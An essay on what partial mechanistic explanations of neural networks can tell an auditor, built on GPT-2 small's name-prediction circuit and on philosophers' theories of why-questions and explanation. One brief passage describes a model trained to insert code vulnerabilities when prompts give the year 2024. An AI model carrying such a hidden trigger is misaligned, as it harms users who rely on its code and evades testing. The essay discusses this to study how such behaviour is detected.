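# Partial mechanistic explanations of neural networks: when they answer the question asked

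## Neural networks, mechanistic explanations and the ways they can be partial

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from many numbers, called weights, which a training process adjusts automatically. Developers design the training process but do not write the procedure that the finished network follows. For most of what large networks do, nobody knows that procedure in any detail. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to recover it by examining a network's internal parts and working out how they produce its behaviour.

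The explanations this research produces are nearly always partial. Suppose an auditor, such as an evaluator or regulator whose judgement about a network other people will rely on, asks why a language model gave a certain output. Researchers reply by naming a few dozen of its thousands of internal components and describing what each contributes. This may be a good answer, or it may omit what the auditor was worried about, and the auditor can't tell which from the number of components listed. To tell the two cases apart, one has to know what the components are, what makes an explanation mechanistic, and how it can be incomplete.

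### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. Most current language models use a design called the transformer, in which each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. For example, a head can move information from a name to a word ten words later. The second part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, which add up weighted inputs and pass the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The values that all these parts compute are called activations and, unlike the weights, they change with the text.

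Heads and MLPs do not overwrite what came before them. They add their output to a running total at each position, the residual stream, which later layers read. Leaving aside some rescaling, the stream after a layer is

stream out = stream in + attention(stream in) + MLP(stream in + attention(stream in)).

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) explains that this additive form lets researchers split the final state into contributions from individual components. The split does not fully separate the components' effects, because what a late component adds depends on what earlier ones wrote. Still, it gives meaning to the claim that one head pushed the output a certain way and another had little effect. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the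 higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token.

One small case will serve as an example throughout. GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it continues with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced most of this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. The model is tiny by present standards and the task is trivial, but this makes the example useful because the behaviour is one token long and easy to describe exactly. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a 2026 review, takes its strongest evidence from well-scoped cases of this sort.

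 It is a favourable case, then, and a much larger model doing something harder is unlikely to be easier to explain.

Wang and colleagues measure the behaviour with the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A positive value means that the model favours the right name, giving it a higher probability than the wrong one. Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so a difference of *d* makes "Mary" *e*^*d* times as probable as "John". The average difference across 100,000 generated sentences of this kind was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name was the more probable of the two in 99.3% of the sentences. But its average probability was only 49%, so about half of the probability went to other continuations, presumably words such as "the" or "his". The logit difference doesn't take these into account, so an explanation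 built on it explains why the model favours "Mary" over "John", but not why it predicts a name at all.

Attention heads and neurons are the obvious parts to cite because the network's design already marks them off, but they make awkward units. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trouble with attention heads. Many researchers therefore look for directions in activation space. The activations at one place in the network form a list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern spread over many neurons, and moving the activations along it may make the model behave as if, for instance, the text were more positive in tone. Researchers usually call such a direction a feature, but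 people also use the word for the thing the pattern stands for, which is not a component of the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes this double use as a source of confusion.

A circuit is a set of components, together with the connections between them, that researchers hold responsible for one behaviour.

### Finding out what a component does

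Because a network is software, researchers can change any part of it and run it again. One such intervention, ablation, removes a component's contribution. The crudest version sets the component's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the network may depend on the component's usual output. Wang and colleagues instead substitute the component's average output over sentences of the same form that contain three unrelated names. This average preserves the information that a name appears in a given position, but not which name it is or that one name occurs twice. The information an ablation removes therefore depends on the replacement value the researcher chooses.

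Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. For example, one can run GPT-2 small on "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John", and save the activations. One then runs the model on the same sentence with "John gave" in place of "Mary gave", where the right answer is "Mary", and overwrites one head's output with the saved value. If the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" drops, that head carries information that distinguishes the two sentences. Everything the sentences share stays fixed, so the choice of sentences determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from an Italian version of the prompt shows where the model keeps track of the language,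 while patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" shows where it processes the landmark.

The direction of copying also affects what is tested. Copying an activation from a run with the behaviour into a run without it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether the original activation was necessary to keep the behaviour going, and neither result implies the other.

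### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Philosophers of science developed the idea of a mechanistic explanation largely from cases in biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition, on which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions, organised in a certain way, are responsible for that phenomenon. In the running example, the phenomenon is the preference for "Mary" over "John". The parts might be attention heads, and their activities might include attending to an earlier word or copying a name forward. The organisation is which part reads from which. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) applies the same scheme to deep networks in general.

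Researchers can often read a piece of information off a network's activations even though the network makes no use of it. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare this to throwing block letters into a pond, where good enough equipment might recover the word from the ripples even though the pond does nothing with the word. An ablation that damages the behaviour shows that a component matters, but not what it does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish that finding from two later ones, which operation the component performs and how the operations of several components depend on each other. A list of important heads identifies parts and a phenomenon but not the activities and organisation that the definition also requires, so it is at best the start of a mechanistic explanation.

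A network's weights and architecture can be inspected and together fix every output, so one might say that they already provide a complete explanation. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) takes roughly this view. It argues that a full account of a network's nodes and signals does explain its output, and that complexity makes the account harder to understand but no less an explanation. Millière and Buckner disagree, holding that a complete mathematical description would on its own be useless as an explanation of what the network does in a specific context. The dispute is partly over the word "explanation", and it makes little practical difference to an auditor. Both sides grant that nobody learns why the model said "Mary" by reading through its weights. The full description contains whatever mattered but doesn't identify which parts those were. Explaining an output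 therefore involves leaving things out, and the fact that an explanation is partial cannot by itself count against it.

Three other kinds of account can look like mechanistic explanations. One is input attribution, which scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. In the running example, it might pick out "Mary" and the second "John", but it would not show what the network does with either.

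A bare prediction does not explain how a network computes its answer. The rule "the model will choose the name that occurs only once" predicts GPT-2 small's preference very well in these sentences, but two networks could both follow it and compute the answer in quite different ways. The difference becomes serious when conditions change. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Someone who had tested the model only on 2023 prompts could have predicted its behaviour without error until the date changed.

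The last is an account of training, which explains what data and pressures gave a network its mechanism. An auditor may well want this too, for instance to judge whether a fault will return in the next model, but it answers a different question. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that mechanistic work has mostly described what networks have learned, and that much remains to be done on why such mechanisms form.

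### Four ways of being partial

An explanation can omit components. Wang and colleagues concentrated on attention heads and left the MLPs for later work, although the model could no longer perform the task when they knocked out every MLP after the first layer. Their explanation therefore leaves out something the task requires. Omissions are often harder to spot than this one. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers may identify one real causal pathway, such as an MLP that retrieves facts about Paris, without being able to tell whether it produces the behavior alone or together with pathways they have not found.

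An explanation can also fail to cover some inputs. The sentences about Mary and John all came from 15 templates, filled in with random names, places and objects. The templates don't include stories with three characters or stories in which the drink changes hands twice. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results support claims only about the prompts that researchers tested. One line of research finds circuits that explain only how the model reached its output for a single prompt.

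An explanation can also be partial by leaving out detail. Treating an attention head as one unit with one job omits the details of its computation over several weight matrices, much as a biologist may describe a neuron firing without discussing ion channels. Some loss of detail is unavoidable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that every interpretation of a network holds at some chosen scale of precision, and that an explanation at maximal precision would include a great deal of noise along with anything useful. On their view, the right level of detail depends on what the explanation is for, so a rough account may be enough for steering a model, while a guarantee about its safety would need a more detailed one.

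Finally, an explanation may leave part of the behaviour unexplained. If the cited heads, with everything else ablated, produced a logit difference of 3.0 where the whole model produces 3.56, about 16% of the effect would be unexplained. We couldn't tell from the percentage alone whether this remainder came from small contributions by hundreds of components or from one further mechanism that nobody has looked for.

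These shortfalls are surprisingly independent. A circuit could reproduce the whole logit difference on its 15 templates and fail on a sixteenth. It could also omit components and still reproduce the measured behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which normally take no part in a task but step in when the heads that usually perform it are disabled. An auditor doesn't need an explanation that includes backup heads to learn why GPT-2 small output "Mary" on an ordinary run, but without them will get the wrong answer about whether disabling the cited heads would stop the behaviour.

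## Explanation as an answer to a question

On the question-relative view, an explanation is an answer to a question, and nobody can judge how good it is without knowing the question. Philosophers also call this view erotetic, after a Greek word for questioning. As one would expect on this view, the backup heads matter to one question about GPT-2 small and not to another.

### Why-questions and their contrasts

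Sylvain Bromberger gave the first influential theory of why-questions in 1966. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*, he wanted to define the correct answer by its logical form, as far as possible. His theory starts from a false rule, such as "no gas expands". The rule becomes true with an "unless" clause listing every circumstance in which a gas does expand, and Bromberger called the repaired rule an abnormic law. If a gas expanded because its temperature rose at constant pressure, the rise in temperature is the correct answer to why it expanded, because that is the exception that applied.

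Logical form turned out not to be enough to rule out bad explanations. Suppose a pole is 40 feet high, so that a 50-foot wire stretched tight from its top would touch the ground 30 feet from its base. One can deduce the pole's height from this fact about the wire, but nobody would accept the fact as the reason the pole is that high. Paul Teller argued in 1974 that Bromberger's theory has to count it as the reason.

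In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, a chapter of *The Scientific Image*, van Fraassen (1980) suggests that Bromberger needed abnormic laws only because his theory left out the unspoken "rather than" in why-questions. Someone who asks why Adam ate the apple may want to know why he ate it rather than a pear, or rather than refusing it. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* uses the same example to show that whether "because he was hungry" answers the question at all depends on the contrast.

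For van Fraassen a why-question therefore has three parts:

Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩.

P is the topic, the fact that someone wants explained. X is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes P. R is the relevance relation, which determines what counts as a reason. R is needed because people can agree on the topic and the alternatives but want different kinds of reason. If someone asks why blood circulates, one person may reply that the heart pumps it and another that the tissues need oxygen.

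A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A", where A must bear the relation R to P and X. It is true when P and A are true and every other member of X is false. The word "because" only signals that the speaker is offering A as a reason of the kind requested. Anyone who asks the question therefore presupposes that P is true, that no other member of X is, and that at least one relevant A is true.

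Van Fraassen calls a statement a partial answer if a direct answer implies it, and a complete answer if it implies a direct answer. Explanations of networks are called partial in a different sense. One could omit nearly all of a network's components and still be a complete answer by his definition, because a single true and relevant reason is enough.

### Three questions about one word

Suppose GPT-2 small ranks "Mary" as the most likely next word in a sentence, and someone asks why. They may want to know why "Mary" rather than "John". The topic is then that the model ranks "Mary" first, and the alternative is that it ranks "John" first. They may want to know why "Mary" rather than "the", which has the same topic but a different alternative. Or they may want to know why the model predicted a name rather than something else, which changes both the alternative and the topic, since the topic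 is now that the model ranks some name first.

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found answers the question "why 'Mary' rather than 'John'?". Some of its heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Others pass this signal to the name movers, heads that copy whatever name they attend to into the output. The signal turns the name movers' attention away from "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that. This explains little about why the model predicted a name at all, because if the signal had failed, the name movers might have copied "John", which is also a name.

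The choice of measurement partly determines which components an explanation includes. If a component adds *a* to the logit of "Mary" and *b* to the logit of "John", the logit difference changes by *a* − *b*. A component that adds 2 to the logit of every name and nothing to the logit of "the" leaves this difference unchanged. A researcher looking for components that affect the difference will therefore pass over it, and an explanation of why the model favours "Mary" over "John" can omit it. But the component multiplies the odds of "Mary" against "the" by *e*², or about 7.4, so an explanation of why the model favours "Mary" over "the" has to include it.

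The ablations narrow the question further. The averages that Wang and colleagues substitute still carry the information that some name is being passed on, and their circuit experiments left the MLPs running. Much of what led the model to expect a name could therefore have stayed in place when they ablated every head outside the circuit. To study that expectation, researchers would want to compare names as a group with other words, and to take the averages from sentences that call for something else, such as "John drank a glass of". The resulting circuit might or might not share heads with the published one.

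Some philosophers think contrasts are an unnecessary complication. David-Hillel Ruben and Dennis Temple argued in the 1980s that "why P rather than Q?" only means "why P and not Q?". Mark Risjord's reply applies well to language models. If the model ranks "Mary" first, it follows logically that it doesn't rank "John" or "the" first. "'Mary' and not 'John'" and "'Mary' and not 'the'" are therefore both equivalent to "Mary", so on Ruben and Temple's proposal, "why 'Mary' rather than 'John'?" and "why 'Mary' rather than 'the'?" would be the same question. But the imagined component that raises every name belongs only in the answer to the second.

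Others accept contrastive questions but restrict which contrasts are allowed. Peter Lipton held that a sensible contrastive question needs a fact and an alternative with similar causal histories, and that the answer should cite a difference between those histories. Elliott Sober's question of why the composer Kodály was a Hungarian rather than a vegetarian fails such requirements. Activation patching is close to an experimental version of Lipton's approach because it uses pairs of nearly identical prompts.

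By picking a metric and a pair of prompts, a researcher also picks a contrast, perhaps without thinking about it. The person asking the question has a contrast in mind too, but often doesn't state it. *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026), a study of how people and language models infer the unstated alternative, found no earlier work on how well the contrastive reading of a question matches the alternative that people infer. An auditor would do better to state the contrast than to leave the researcher to guess it.

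### Judging an answer

A relevant reason counts as an answer, but not necessarily a good one. Van Fraassen judges "because A" by how probable A is given what we already accept, how strongly A favours the topic over the alternatives, and how it compares with other possible answers. He says he is less confident in this part of the theory.

Judging whether A favours the topic requires setting aside the knowledge that the topic is true, because otherwise its probability is already 1 and nothing could raise it. The judgement then depends on the topic's standing relative to the alternatives, which can improve even as the topic becomes less probable. For example, suppose a head subtracts 1 from the logit of "Mary" and 4 from the logit of "John". If "John" already had little probability, "Mary" will become less probable because other words gain. But the odds of "Mary" against "John" rise by a factor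 of *e*³, about 20. The head therefore belongs in an explanation of why the model predicts "Mary" rather than "John", even though it lowers the probability of "Mary".

Comparing answers relies on what philosophers call screening off. Suppose the right name came first in every test sentence. "Because 'Mary' came first" would then seem a fair answer. But if the order of the names makes no further difference to the model's preference once we know which name occurs twice, the repetition screens off the order, and an answer citing the repetition is better. Only sentences in which the right name comes second could reveal this.

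The test is much less useful for choosing among the stages of a network's computation, because in a deterministic process each stage screens off the ones before it, as van Fraassen noticed. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, object that the criterion would always favour the latest cause in a chain. A network's layers form such a chain. The residual stream after the last layer screens off everything earlier, but "because the final state favoured 'Mary'" is a very uninformative answer.

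### What would have happened otherwise

The philosopher James Woodward has a different view of what a good explanation provides. As Harding and colleagues present it, explaining an outcome means giving someone the resources to answer questions about how the outcome would have changed if an intervention had changed the conditions, which Woodward calls what-if-things-had-been-different questions. An intervention here is an ideal manipulation that changes one part of a system and affects the other parts only through that change.

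This fits interpretability well, since every ablation or patching experiment answers one such question. It also adds to the contrast class, which lists alternative outcomes but not the changes the asker is interested in. Two people might both ask why the model favoured "Mary" over "John", one wanting to know what a different prompt would have done and the other what removing a head would do. The account of the name movers lets the first person correctly predict that the model would have favoured "John" if "Mary" had been the repeated name. The second person needs the account to include the backup heads as well.

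### Some of the causes or all of them

Linguists and philosophers who study the meaning of questions distinguish two kinds of answer. If a visitor asks where one can buy an Italian newspaper, naming one shop is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on questions calls this a mention-some reading. A host who asks who is coming to dinner usually wants an exhaustive answer, such as "only Paul and Nina", which means that nobody else is coming.

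"Which heads make the model favour 'Mary' over 'John'?" can be read as a request for some of the heads (mention-some) or all of them (exhaustive). A researcher can support a mention-some answer by ablating a head and showing that the logit difference falls. An exhaustive answer also implies that the unlisted heads don't contribute, so it needs evidence about them too. Ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads separately is easy, but it would not be enough, because a backup head may make no difference until another head is ablated.

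Van Fraassen's form of answer, "because A", is naturally a mention-some answer, meaning that it gives A as a reason and leaves open whether there are others. Someone who needs every reason has to ask for all of them. An engineer who wants to shift the model's preference may need only one place to intervene, but an auditor who must certify that disabling certain heads removes the behaviour needs to know that nothing else can produce it.

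### What keeps relevance in check

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon made the best-known objection to van Fraassen's theory in 1987, arguing that it puts no limits on the relevance relation R. If R can be any relation, any truth can be the core of an explanation of any other. Their example is the question why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on some other day of that year. If R is astral influence, a true description of the positions of the planets would count as an answer.

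Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, reply that this objection misreads van Fraassen's theory, a point they credit to Alan Richardson. In the theory, accepted science first determines which factors are relevant at all, and context then selects among them. Since no accepted science recognises astral influence, the right response is to reject the question rather than evaluate answers to it. Their reply seems right as a reading of van Fraassen. The two sides may also disagree less than the argument suggests, since Kitcher and Salmon allowed that genuine relevance relations might depend on the branch of science and its stage of development.

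But the reply makes the theory depend heavily on background science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* objects that such a theory gives no guidance when scientists agree that a model is true but disagree about whether it explains anything. Interpretability researchers are often in this position. They may agree that one can read a piece of information off a network's activations but disagree about whether this helps explain the output, and they have no settled science of neural networks to consult.

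Harding and colleagues note that a defender of van Fraassen could define relevance as causal dependence in Woodward's sense, meaning that an intervention on the cause would change the effect. A component would then be relevant to the question of why the model favoured "Mary" rather than "John" if some intervention on it changed which name the model favoured, or by how much. Information in the activations that affects nothing downstream would fail this test, as would the positions of the planets. The restriction suits why-questions about a network's mechanism, but it doesn't cover some others, such as those about a developer's motive.

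### Explanations as facts in the world

Some philosophers think an account of explanation should not start from questions. Craver (2014), in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, distinguishes four things that people say explain the action potential, the electrical signal that travels along a neuron: a lecturer speaking to a class, a mathematical model, the lecturer's mental picture of the mechanism (in a strained sense), and the flow of sodium and potassium ions across the cell membrane. The ion flow explains it in the ontic sense, in which an explanation is a set of facts that would exist even if nobody had discovered them.

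Craver puts the ontic sense of explanation first. A lecturer could tell students that black holes inside the cell cause action potentials, and the students could understand the lecture. The lecturer would have communicated successfully, but the explanation would still be false. For Craver, texts and models explain only to the extent that they describe the facts that actually produce the phenomenon, and questions about audiences are "downstream" of that.

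The question-relative view and objective theories of explanation can agree that once a question is fully specified, the facts determine its answer. Suppose we ask which causes inside GPT-2 small made it favour "Mary" over "John" on a given prompt. Which heads made the difference is then a matter of fact, and an auditor's interests can't turn a head that had no effect into a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on scientific explanation makes the general point that objective theories aren't threatened when people choose what to explain according to their interests. They would be threatened only if interests still determined what counted as the explanation after the thing to be explained had been fully specified.

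Van Fraassen seems to make the stronger claim that the direction of explanation depends on the audience, and he defends it with a story about a tower whose shadow spoils a terrace. The owner explains the length of the shadow by the height of the tower. A housemaid later explains the height by the shadow, which the owner had wanted to fall on the terrace. Critics answer that the owner's earlier wish for such a shadow caused the height, not the shadow itself. The story shows that one can ask about purposes as well as physical causes, but once we know which the question is about, the direction of explanation no longer depends on the audience.

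The two views still disagree about how much an explanation must include. Craver holds that explanatory models should contain "all and only" the information relevant to the phenomenon, and a mention-some answer leaves some of it out. On the question-relative view, one relevant cause can be enough if that is what the asker needed. Craver could reply that such an answer conveys part of the explanation, and the dispute would then be about which of the two should be called the explanation. For an auditor, it matters more that both views agree that the truth of an answer depends on facts about the network, whatever the question is.

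### What the asker knows and wants

Harding and colleagues give the most precise account of how an explanation can depend on the person receiving it. They model a listener who has to choose an action without knowing how the world works. Each action has a reward in each possible causal situation. The goodness of an explanation *m* is the listener's expected reward after hearing it, minus the expected reward without it:

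Goodness(*m*) = Σₐ π(*a* | *m*) · R(*a*) − Σₐ π₀(*a*) · R(*a*).

Here π(*a* | *m*) is the probability that the listener chooses action *a* after hearing *m*, π₀(*a*) is the probability of that choice with no explanation, and R(*a*) is the actual reward for *a* (not van Fraassen's R). If goodness is negative, giving no explanation would have been better.

In one of their examples, a thatched house burns down during a drought, and Bob, whose own roof is thatched, asks why. The fire needed both the thatch and the drought. Bob starts with four equally likely possibilities: only thatch matters, only drought matters, both are necessary, or either is sufficient. "Because of the thatch" rules out that only drought matters, and "because of the drought" rules out that only thatch matters, so the two answers are equally informative, but the one about thatch is more useful. Replacing the roof has a reward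 of 0, while keeping it has a reward of 1 if only drought matters and −1 otherwise. Bob's expected reward for keeping the roof is therefore −1/3 after hearing about the drought and −1 after hearing about the thatch. Listeners in the model are more likely to choose better options, but sometimes choose worse ones, so the answer about thatch makes Bob more likely to replace the roof, which is the right choice.

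Rune Nyrup and Diana Robinson's explanatory pragmatism, which they developed with medical AI in mind, likewise treats explainability as relative to a context, an audience and a purpose. It seems hard to deny that purposes matter, but an auditor's purpose can matter by determining the question, including the contrast, the inputs, the interventions of interest and whether the answer must be exhaustive. Once the question is explicit, the audience doesn't affect whether an explanation answers it correctly. Two auditors with different backgrounds may still need different wording and amounts of introduction to understand the same answer.

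Another of Harding and colleagues' examples shows how a true answer can mislead. Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, whose birthday he also forgot, and finds Charlie cross. Alice says this is because Bob was late. Bob concludes that the birthday had nothing to do with it, since Alice would have mentioned it. He treats a mention-some answer as an exhaustive one. His inference is reasonable because Harding and colleagues assume, in these examples, that the speaker knows all the causes and wants only to help. Interpretability researchers rarely know all the causes, and a developer replying to a regulator may have other aims besides helping. An auditor who hears "these heads produce the behaviour" therefore can't rely on Bob's assumptions to infer that nothing else does.

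An explanation can satisfy the asker without being adequate, meaning good enough to answer the stated question correctly. Craver's students, for example, were satisfied by an explanation involving black holes. Conversely, an auditor may find a correct and sufficient answer too technical to be convincing. The philosopher Peter Achinstein draws a related distinction between correct explanations, which are true, and good ones, which also suit their audience. In *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues propose a sensible order for handling adequacy and satisfaction. They first ask whether a theory of an opaque model agrees with the model's observed behaviour and predicts new cases well enough. They then let the user's preferences, such as for shorter rules, decide among the theories that pass.

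### When the question rests on a mistake

Suppose an auditor asks why GPT-2 small prefers women's names in sentences like the one about Mary and John. A researcher could reply that the name movers copied "Mary" into the output. This is true of that sentence, but it would leave the auditor believing something false. If Mary had been the one giving the drink, the model would have favoured "John". The auditor needs a corrective answer, van Fraassen's term for one that denies a presupposition of the question. Here, the corrective answer is that the model has no such preference in these sentences and favours whichever name occurs once.

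For van Fraassen, whether a question arises depends on what the people discussing it already accept. Their shared background has to imply that the topic is true and the alternatives are false. This describes conversations well, but it doesn't prevent people from explaining something that isn't true. If the auditor and the researcher both believed that the model preferred women's names, the question would arise between them and they could settle on an answer even if the model had no such preference. They would have to test for the preference separately, by running the model on sentences with the names exchanged. Averages can hide the same mistake on a smaller scale. In 0.7% of Wang and colleagues' sentences, the model did not favour the right name, so there is no preference for the right name to explain in those sentences.

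Even a question without such errors may have no answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on questions describes ten people with untreated syphilis, one of whom develops paresis, a form of paralysis. If paresis strikes at random, there may be no reason why that person developed it rather than the other nine. Language models in everyday use often select the next word by a random draw, weighted by the probabilities the network has computed. If a model outputs "Mary" on one run and "the" on the next, with the same prompt and the same probabilities, no component explains why the first run produced "Mary" rather than "the". A researcher can still explain why each word had the probability it did, which may be the question the auditor needs to ask.

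## What an explanation may leave out

A researcher who knows which question to answer still has to decide how much of the network to mention. GPT-2 small has more than 100 million weights, and nobody who asks why it favours "Mary" wants an account of every one. Philosophers of science have worked on the general problem of what an explanation may leave out since the 1940s, mostly with examples from history, physics and biology.

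### Sketches and partial explanations

Carl Hempel thought that explaining a fact means deriving it, or its probability, from general laws and particular circumstances. Hardly anyone explains things this way in practice, so his *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science* (1965) describes several ways in which real explanations fall short. If I say that the butter melted because I put it in a hot pan, I leave out the law about butter and heat because you already know it. Hempel considers this kind of omission harmless. An explanation sketch, such as "Something in the MLPs makes the model expect a name", is less complete. It gives only an outline that further research would have to fill in and test.

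Hempel uses "partial explanation" more narrowly than people do when they talk about neural networks. His example is a slip of the pen by Freud, who wrote "Thursday, October 20th" under a date in September. A patient was due on 20 October, and Freud explained the slip as expressing his wish that the day had already come. Hempel grants, for the sake of argument, a law that slips express strong wishes. The law still implies only that the slip would express the wish in some way, and Freud could have done that in many other ways. So although the explanation seems to account for this particular slip, it shows only that the slip would belong to a wider class, those that express the wish.

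Explanations of networks can fail in the same way. Suppose someone explains the output "Mary" by saying that the model has learned that people usually give drinks to other people. At best this explains why the model predicts a word for a person, but not why it predicts "Mary" rather than "John".

Whether an omission matters can also depend on how precisely one describes the fact to be explained. Hempel imagines a copper rod that is heated and stretched at the same time. He thinks either factor is enough to explain why the rod got longer, so an explanation that cites only one is not incomplete. Explaining why it lengthened by a certain amount requires both factors and a law about their joint effect. Likewise, a few heads might explain why GPT-2 small's average logit difference is positive, but explaining why it is 3.56 would require every component that shifts it appreciably.

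Hempel also argues that nobody could explain an event completely, if that means explaining every aspect of it. The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 has endless aspects, including the temperature of the lava at every point and every book later written about it. We can explain why the eruption lasted as long as it did, but not the eruption as a whole. A regulation that required developers to "fully explain" their models would have the same problem. An explanation also doesn't have to explain every fact it cites, because each further explanation would cite facts that needed explaining too. An account of the name movers can be good even if nobody knows why training produced them.

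### Explaining by giving some of the information

Hempel requires an explanation to supply a derivation, so a statement either meets his standard or doesn't. Peter Railton, in *Probability, Explanation, and Information* (1981), places explanations on a continuum instead. He imagines an ideal explanatory text for each fact, which would describe all the causes leading up to it, the mechanisms involved and the derivations of the relevant laws, at every level of analysis. The text might be infinitely long, and nobody will ever write one. But a statement explains to the extent that it would help someone who hasn't seen the text to answer questions about it. If a Geiger counter is clicking because a nearby rock contains uranium, saying so conveys a central feature of the text, even without mentioning alpha decay. Railton accepts even the remark that the ideal text has more than a hundred words,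 though he puts it at the very bottom of the continuum.

According to Railton, scientists aim to be able to fill in any part of an ideal text, not to write out the whole text. This helps answer the suggestion that a network's weights already explain its behaviour. Anyone with the weights can fill in the lowest level of the text, down to each multiplication. But the text also includes higher levels, at which some heads detect repeated names, and it covers the network's training. Having the weights isn't enough to fill in those parts.

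The ideal text might also help with van Fraassen's difficulty about relevance. Lloyd and Anderson report Wesley Salmon's suggestion that Railton's ideas could provide the objective relations of relevance that a purely pragmatic theory lacks. The facts would then determine what is in the text, and the asker's interests would determine which part to tell.

*Causal Explanation* (Lewis, 1986) holds that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. A car crash may have been caused by an icy road, a bald tyre and a drunk driver, each of which had its own causes, and so on. Answers to why-questions are therefore always partial. Hempel had compared a vague causal claim to a note saying that treasure is hidden somewhere. Lewis replies that the treasure is scattered across the sea floor, and that although we will never find all of it, every coin is worth having and may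 show us where to look next.

Some of this information doesn't name a cause. It may be negative, as when we learn that a CIA agent was present at a politician's death by coincidence and there was no plot. It may also be very weak. A standard example of an empty explanation is that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Lewis notes that even this excludes some possibilities, such as merchants conspiring to sell inert opium and secretly drug the buyers. Similarly, "the model wrote 'Mary' because it has learned to complete such sentences" excludes the possibility that other software inserted the name afterwards. Auditors will often want negative information, for example that nothing in a lending model responds to the applicant's religion. This is much harder to establish than a positive claim about one attention head, because it concerns the whole network.

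These views are of limited use to an auditor. On these views, nearly every true remark about causes explains something, so the fact that a remark explains something is no reason to stop asking. Lewis lists ways an explanation can be unsatisfactory. It may be false, too weak, or about a part of the causal history that the listener didn't ask about, in which case adding more information of the same kind won't help. But he declines to say how much information is enough, because he thinks there is no general answer.

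In 2000, the philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver distinguished two kinds of incomplete explanation, mechanism schemas and mechanism sketches. A schema is an abstract description that someone could fill in with known parts and activities. "Some heads detect the repeated name and steer others towards the remaining one" is a schema, because Wang and colleagues can say which heads these are. A sketch has gaps that nobody can yet fill. Both may consist of a few labelled boxes and arrows, so you have to ask for the missing detail to tell which one you have.

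### Are more details always better?

If filling in a sketch improves it, one might conclude that every added detail improves a mechanistic explanation. Critics have argued that mechanists are committed to this conclusion, and that it refutes them. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. According to mechanists, a model of a mechanism is complete only if it describes everything about the mechanism.
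2. If so, adding details always improves an incomplete model.
3. But scientists often improve their explanations by leaving details out.
4. So mechanists are wrong about what makes a scientific explanation good.

The third step is hard to deny. Leaving out a detail can even make a claim more informative. For example, "If one of the two names occurs twice, the model favours the other" is more informative than the same claim restricted to sentences set in a shop, because the general claim implies the restricted one, but not vice versa.

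Mechanists object to the first step, although some descriptions of their view do seem to invite it. Erasmus and colleagues, for example, say that a successful mechanistic explanation identifies what brings a phenomenon about "without gaps, missing entities or activities". Craver, however, denies thinking that more details are always better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* reports his point that an "ideally complete" explanation would often be unwieldy, and that scientists have legitimate pragmatic reasons to omit details. By itself, this is a rather weak defence, because the unwieldy explanation could still be better if we were able to handle it.

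Craver and David Kaplan gave a stronger reply in 2020. They hold that only relevant details improve an explanation, and that relevance depends on the phenomenon, which they specify as a contrast. A detail irrelevant to the contrast adds nothing, even if it is true, so a complete explanation of why the model favours "Mary" over "John" can omit the imagined component that raises every name. This removes the first step of the argument, and the second step depends on the first.

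Hochstein, in *Mechanistic Mayhem*, thinks that disputes about mechanistic explanation arise partly because people fail to distinguish between mechanisms, representations of mechanisms and mechanistic explanations. That seems right for neural networks. A circuit in GPT-2 small has all its details whether or not anyone describes them, and a diagram that includes very few of them may still explain what somebody asked.

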